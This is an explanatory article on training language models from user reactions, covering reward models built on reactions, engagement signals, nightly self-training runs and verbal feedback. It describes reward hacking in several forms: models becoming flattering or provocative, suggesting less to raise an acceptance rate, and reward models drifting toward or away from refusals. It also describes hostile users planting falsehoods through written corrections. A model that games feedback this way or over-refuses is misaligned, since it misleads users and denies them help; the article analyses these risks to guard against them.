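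Peng and colleagues trained a reward model instead. They sorted reactions into explicit rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction, scored 1 to 4, and left out unclear ones. This gave about 186,000 labelled answers. For each answer, the reward model estimates the probability that the user's reaction y is above each of the first three levels, and the score is

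R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The model needs no preference pairs. Its score is meant to be comparable between prompts, unlike a Bradley–Terry reward.

The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on a test designed to expose a bias toward style and length, ahead of all eight conventional reward models in the comparison, the best of which scored 62.8%. On the older RewardBench, it beat only one of the eight. It was also built on a newer language model than several of them, so the users' reactions may not fully explain its successes.

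Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers found and corrected 572 labels that reflected such complaints, about 0.3% of the data, with a surprisingly large effect. The smaller reward model had preferred the refusal in only 28.5% of cases where refusing was right, and after the correction it did so in 90.4%. But when a request was harmless, it preferred the helpful answer in 72.0% of cases, down from 97.0%, so its strong bias against refusals had become a milder bias towards them.

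When Peng and colleagues used the larger reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%. The score rose this much only when the model kept producing new answers for the reward model to score during training. With pairs prepared beforehand, it rose only to 58.6%.

Peng's and Jin's teams both found that feedback from many users was more useful than the same amount from a few. A developer would therefore probably gain more from a few messages from each of a thousand people than from the long histories of ten.

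### When a reply counts as success

A developer can avoid interpreting messages by checking only whether the user replied, or how long the reply was. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested this on 3.1 million messages from Meta's BlenderBot. They trained models to predict different user reactions, generated 20 candidate chatbot replies to each message and picked the one with the best predicted reaction. The table gives the new replies' lead over the original chatbot's, meaning the percentage of comparisons they won minus the percentage they lost.

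| Reaction used to pick the reply | Lead | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 5 words, with joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Picking replies that would keep the user talking made the chatbot more provocative and no better liked, since an outrageous reply gives the user a good reason to answer. Long answers from users were a better sign, but they can be angry too. Picking replies likely to get a joyful answer halved the share of controversial replies, though Pang and colleagues warn that such a chatbot might avoid serious subjects such as injustice. They did not try reinforcement learning, which could have made all these effects stronger.

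### A model that learns every night

These experiments trained a model once or for a few rounds. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies small models that learn from their work every night for weeks or months. It covers 127 separate runs, which Kongsilp calls lives, using models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters.

In most runs, the model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those overnight. A regular test on 50 other shopping tasks gave it a score out of 100.

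When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work after receiving the user's reaction, the score rose at first and then fell, averaging 52 around day 6, 15 on day 14 and 5 after a year across five runs.

Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. The first version, trained mostly on the reactions that Peng and colleagues had labelled, mistook polite disappointment for full approval. A second version made the same mistake when the simulated users behaved more like people. After the first night, three of its five runs had collapsed to scores of 0 to 3, after learning from one to three failed attempts for which the shopper had warmly thanked the model.

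The third version first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but only between 9 and 22 by day 60, although very few of their lessons were failures. Clear verdicts were rare, so these runs learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline, and suggests testing it by limiting the perfect judge to two lessons a day.

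Learning from users kept working only when the judge filtered out failures and the user could see the outcome. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the model had really changed their booking or order, and 80% of the conversations that the third version accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Customers' mistaken thanks explain only part of this decline, since the rate also fell, to 13%, with a perfect judge. That may be because most of the successes came from one kind of task.

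A judge can read customers' reactions correctly and still select mostly failures for a model to learn from, because customers sometimes approve of failures. In the airline tasks, the judge detected approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures. At those rates, if a model succeeds a quarter of the time, only about 6% of the conversations it learns from will be successes. Retail customers were better informed, and the judge detected approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. But if a model succeeds 11% of the time, about half of the conversations it learns from would still be failures.

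Across 97 of the shopping runs, those with more failures among their lessons ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night is better evidence because the models all started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night. Six of those seven ended with scores of 0 to 3, while 12 of the other 13 ended at 28 or above.

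The study's results may not apply well to larger chatbots. The models in the shop mainly learned to complete a purchase, which they did on 19% of test tasks before training and 99% after learning from true outcomes, but the products they bought matched the requests no better than before. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the third judge after seeing how the simulated shoppers had fooled the second. The study is still a good reason to check early lessons carefully, because a few bad ones can do lasting damage when there are few good ones to outweigh them.

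### Actions instead of words

Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do, such as buying, returning or editing something, because people don't do these things out of politeness. For example, a shopper may thank the model but leave without buying anything. Earlier machine translation research, which Kongsilp cites, also found such indirect signals more useful than star ratings.

Programming suits this approach because programmers using a code editor such as Cursor accept or reject the model's suggested changes as they work, without stopping to rate them. Suppose the model's developer gives it 1 point for an accepted suggestion, −0.5 for a rejected one and 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns p − 0.5(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above one third. The model then learns what to suggest, and also learns to suggest nothing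 when the chance of acceptance is below one third.

The choice of measure matters here too. Imagine 100 places where the model could make a suggestion, of which 40 have a 70% chance of acceptance and 60 have a 40% chance. If it makes every suggestion, programmers accept 52 of them. If it makes only the 40 most likely to be accepted, the acceptance rate rises from 52% to 70%, but programmers accept only 28. A developer who rewarded the acceptance rate would get a model that made fewer suggestions and saved people less work.

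Programmers also accept suggestions before they know whether the code works. They may find a bug an hour later and delete the code. The model's developer could wait to see whether the code is kept, but people also delete good code when their plans change, and code with a security flaw can stay in place for years.

### What a written correction adds

A developer can tell from a thumbs-down that something was wrong with an answer, but may need a written correction to learn what it was. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one answer that is correct but redundant and another that is compact but full of typos. Both might receive a reward of 0.8, although they need opposite changes.

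Their method keeps the words. The model trains on answers together with the comments they received, and learns what kind of answer leads to what kind of comment. The developer then asks for an answer that would earn a good comment, such as that the code is correct and efficient. In theory, the resulting policy is

policy(answer, given the comment) ∝ reference(answer) × P(comment, given the answer)

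Suppose the model writes a slow program 90% of the time and a fast one 10% of the time, and users call 5% of the slow programs and 90% of the fast ones efficient. Asking the model for a program that users would call efficient raises the share of fast ones from 10% to 67%.

Luo and colleagues seem too optimistic in saying that this avoids the risk of reward hacking. The formula is the same as for ordinary RLHF with β = 1 if the reward is the log probability of getting the good comment. If users call flattering answers honest, asking for an answer they would call honest will produce more flattery.

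Written corrections also bring problems that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't. They can be vague or mistaken, or ask for something new, and a language model has to interpret them before anyone can use them. They also give hostile users more power, because a user can write out the falsehood they want the model to learn. Jin and colleagues told the model to keep its rewrites safe whatever the user asked, but that wouldn't stop a false correction that looks harmless.

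But the extra detail can make a correction easier to check. If a user writes that a program fails when a list is empty, the developer can run it on an empty list before training on the complaint. A thumbs-down on the same program gives the developer no specific failure to test.
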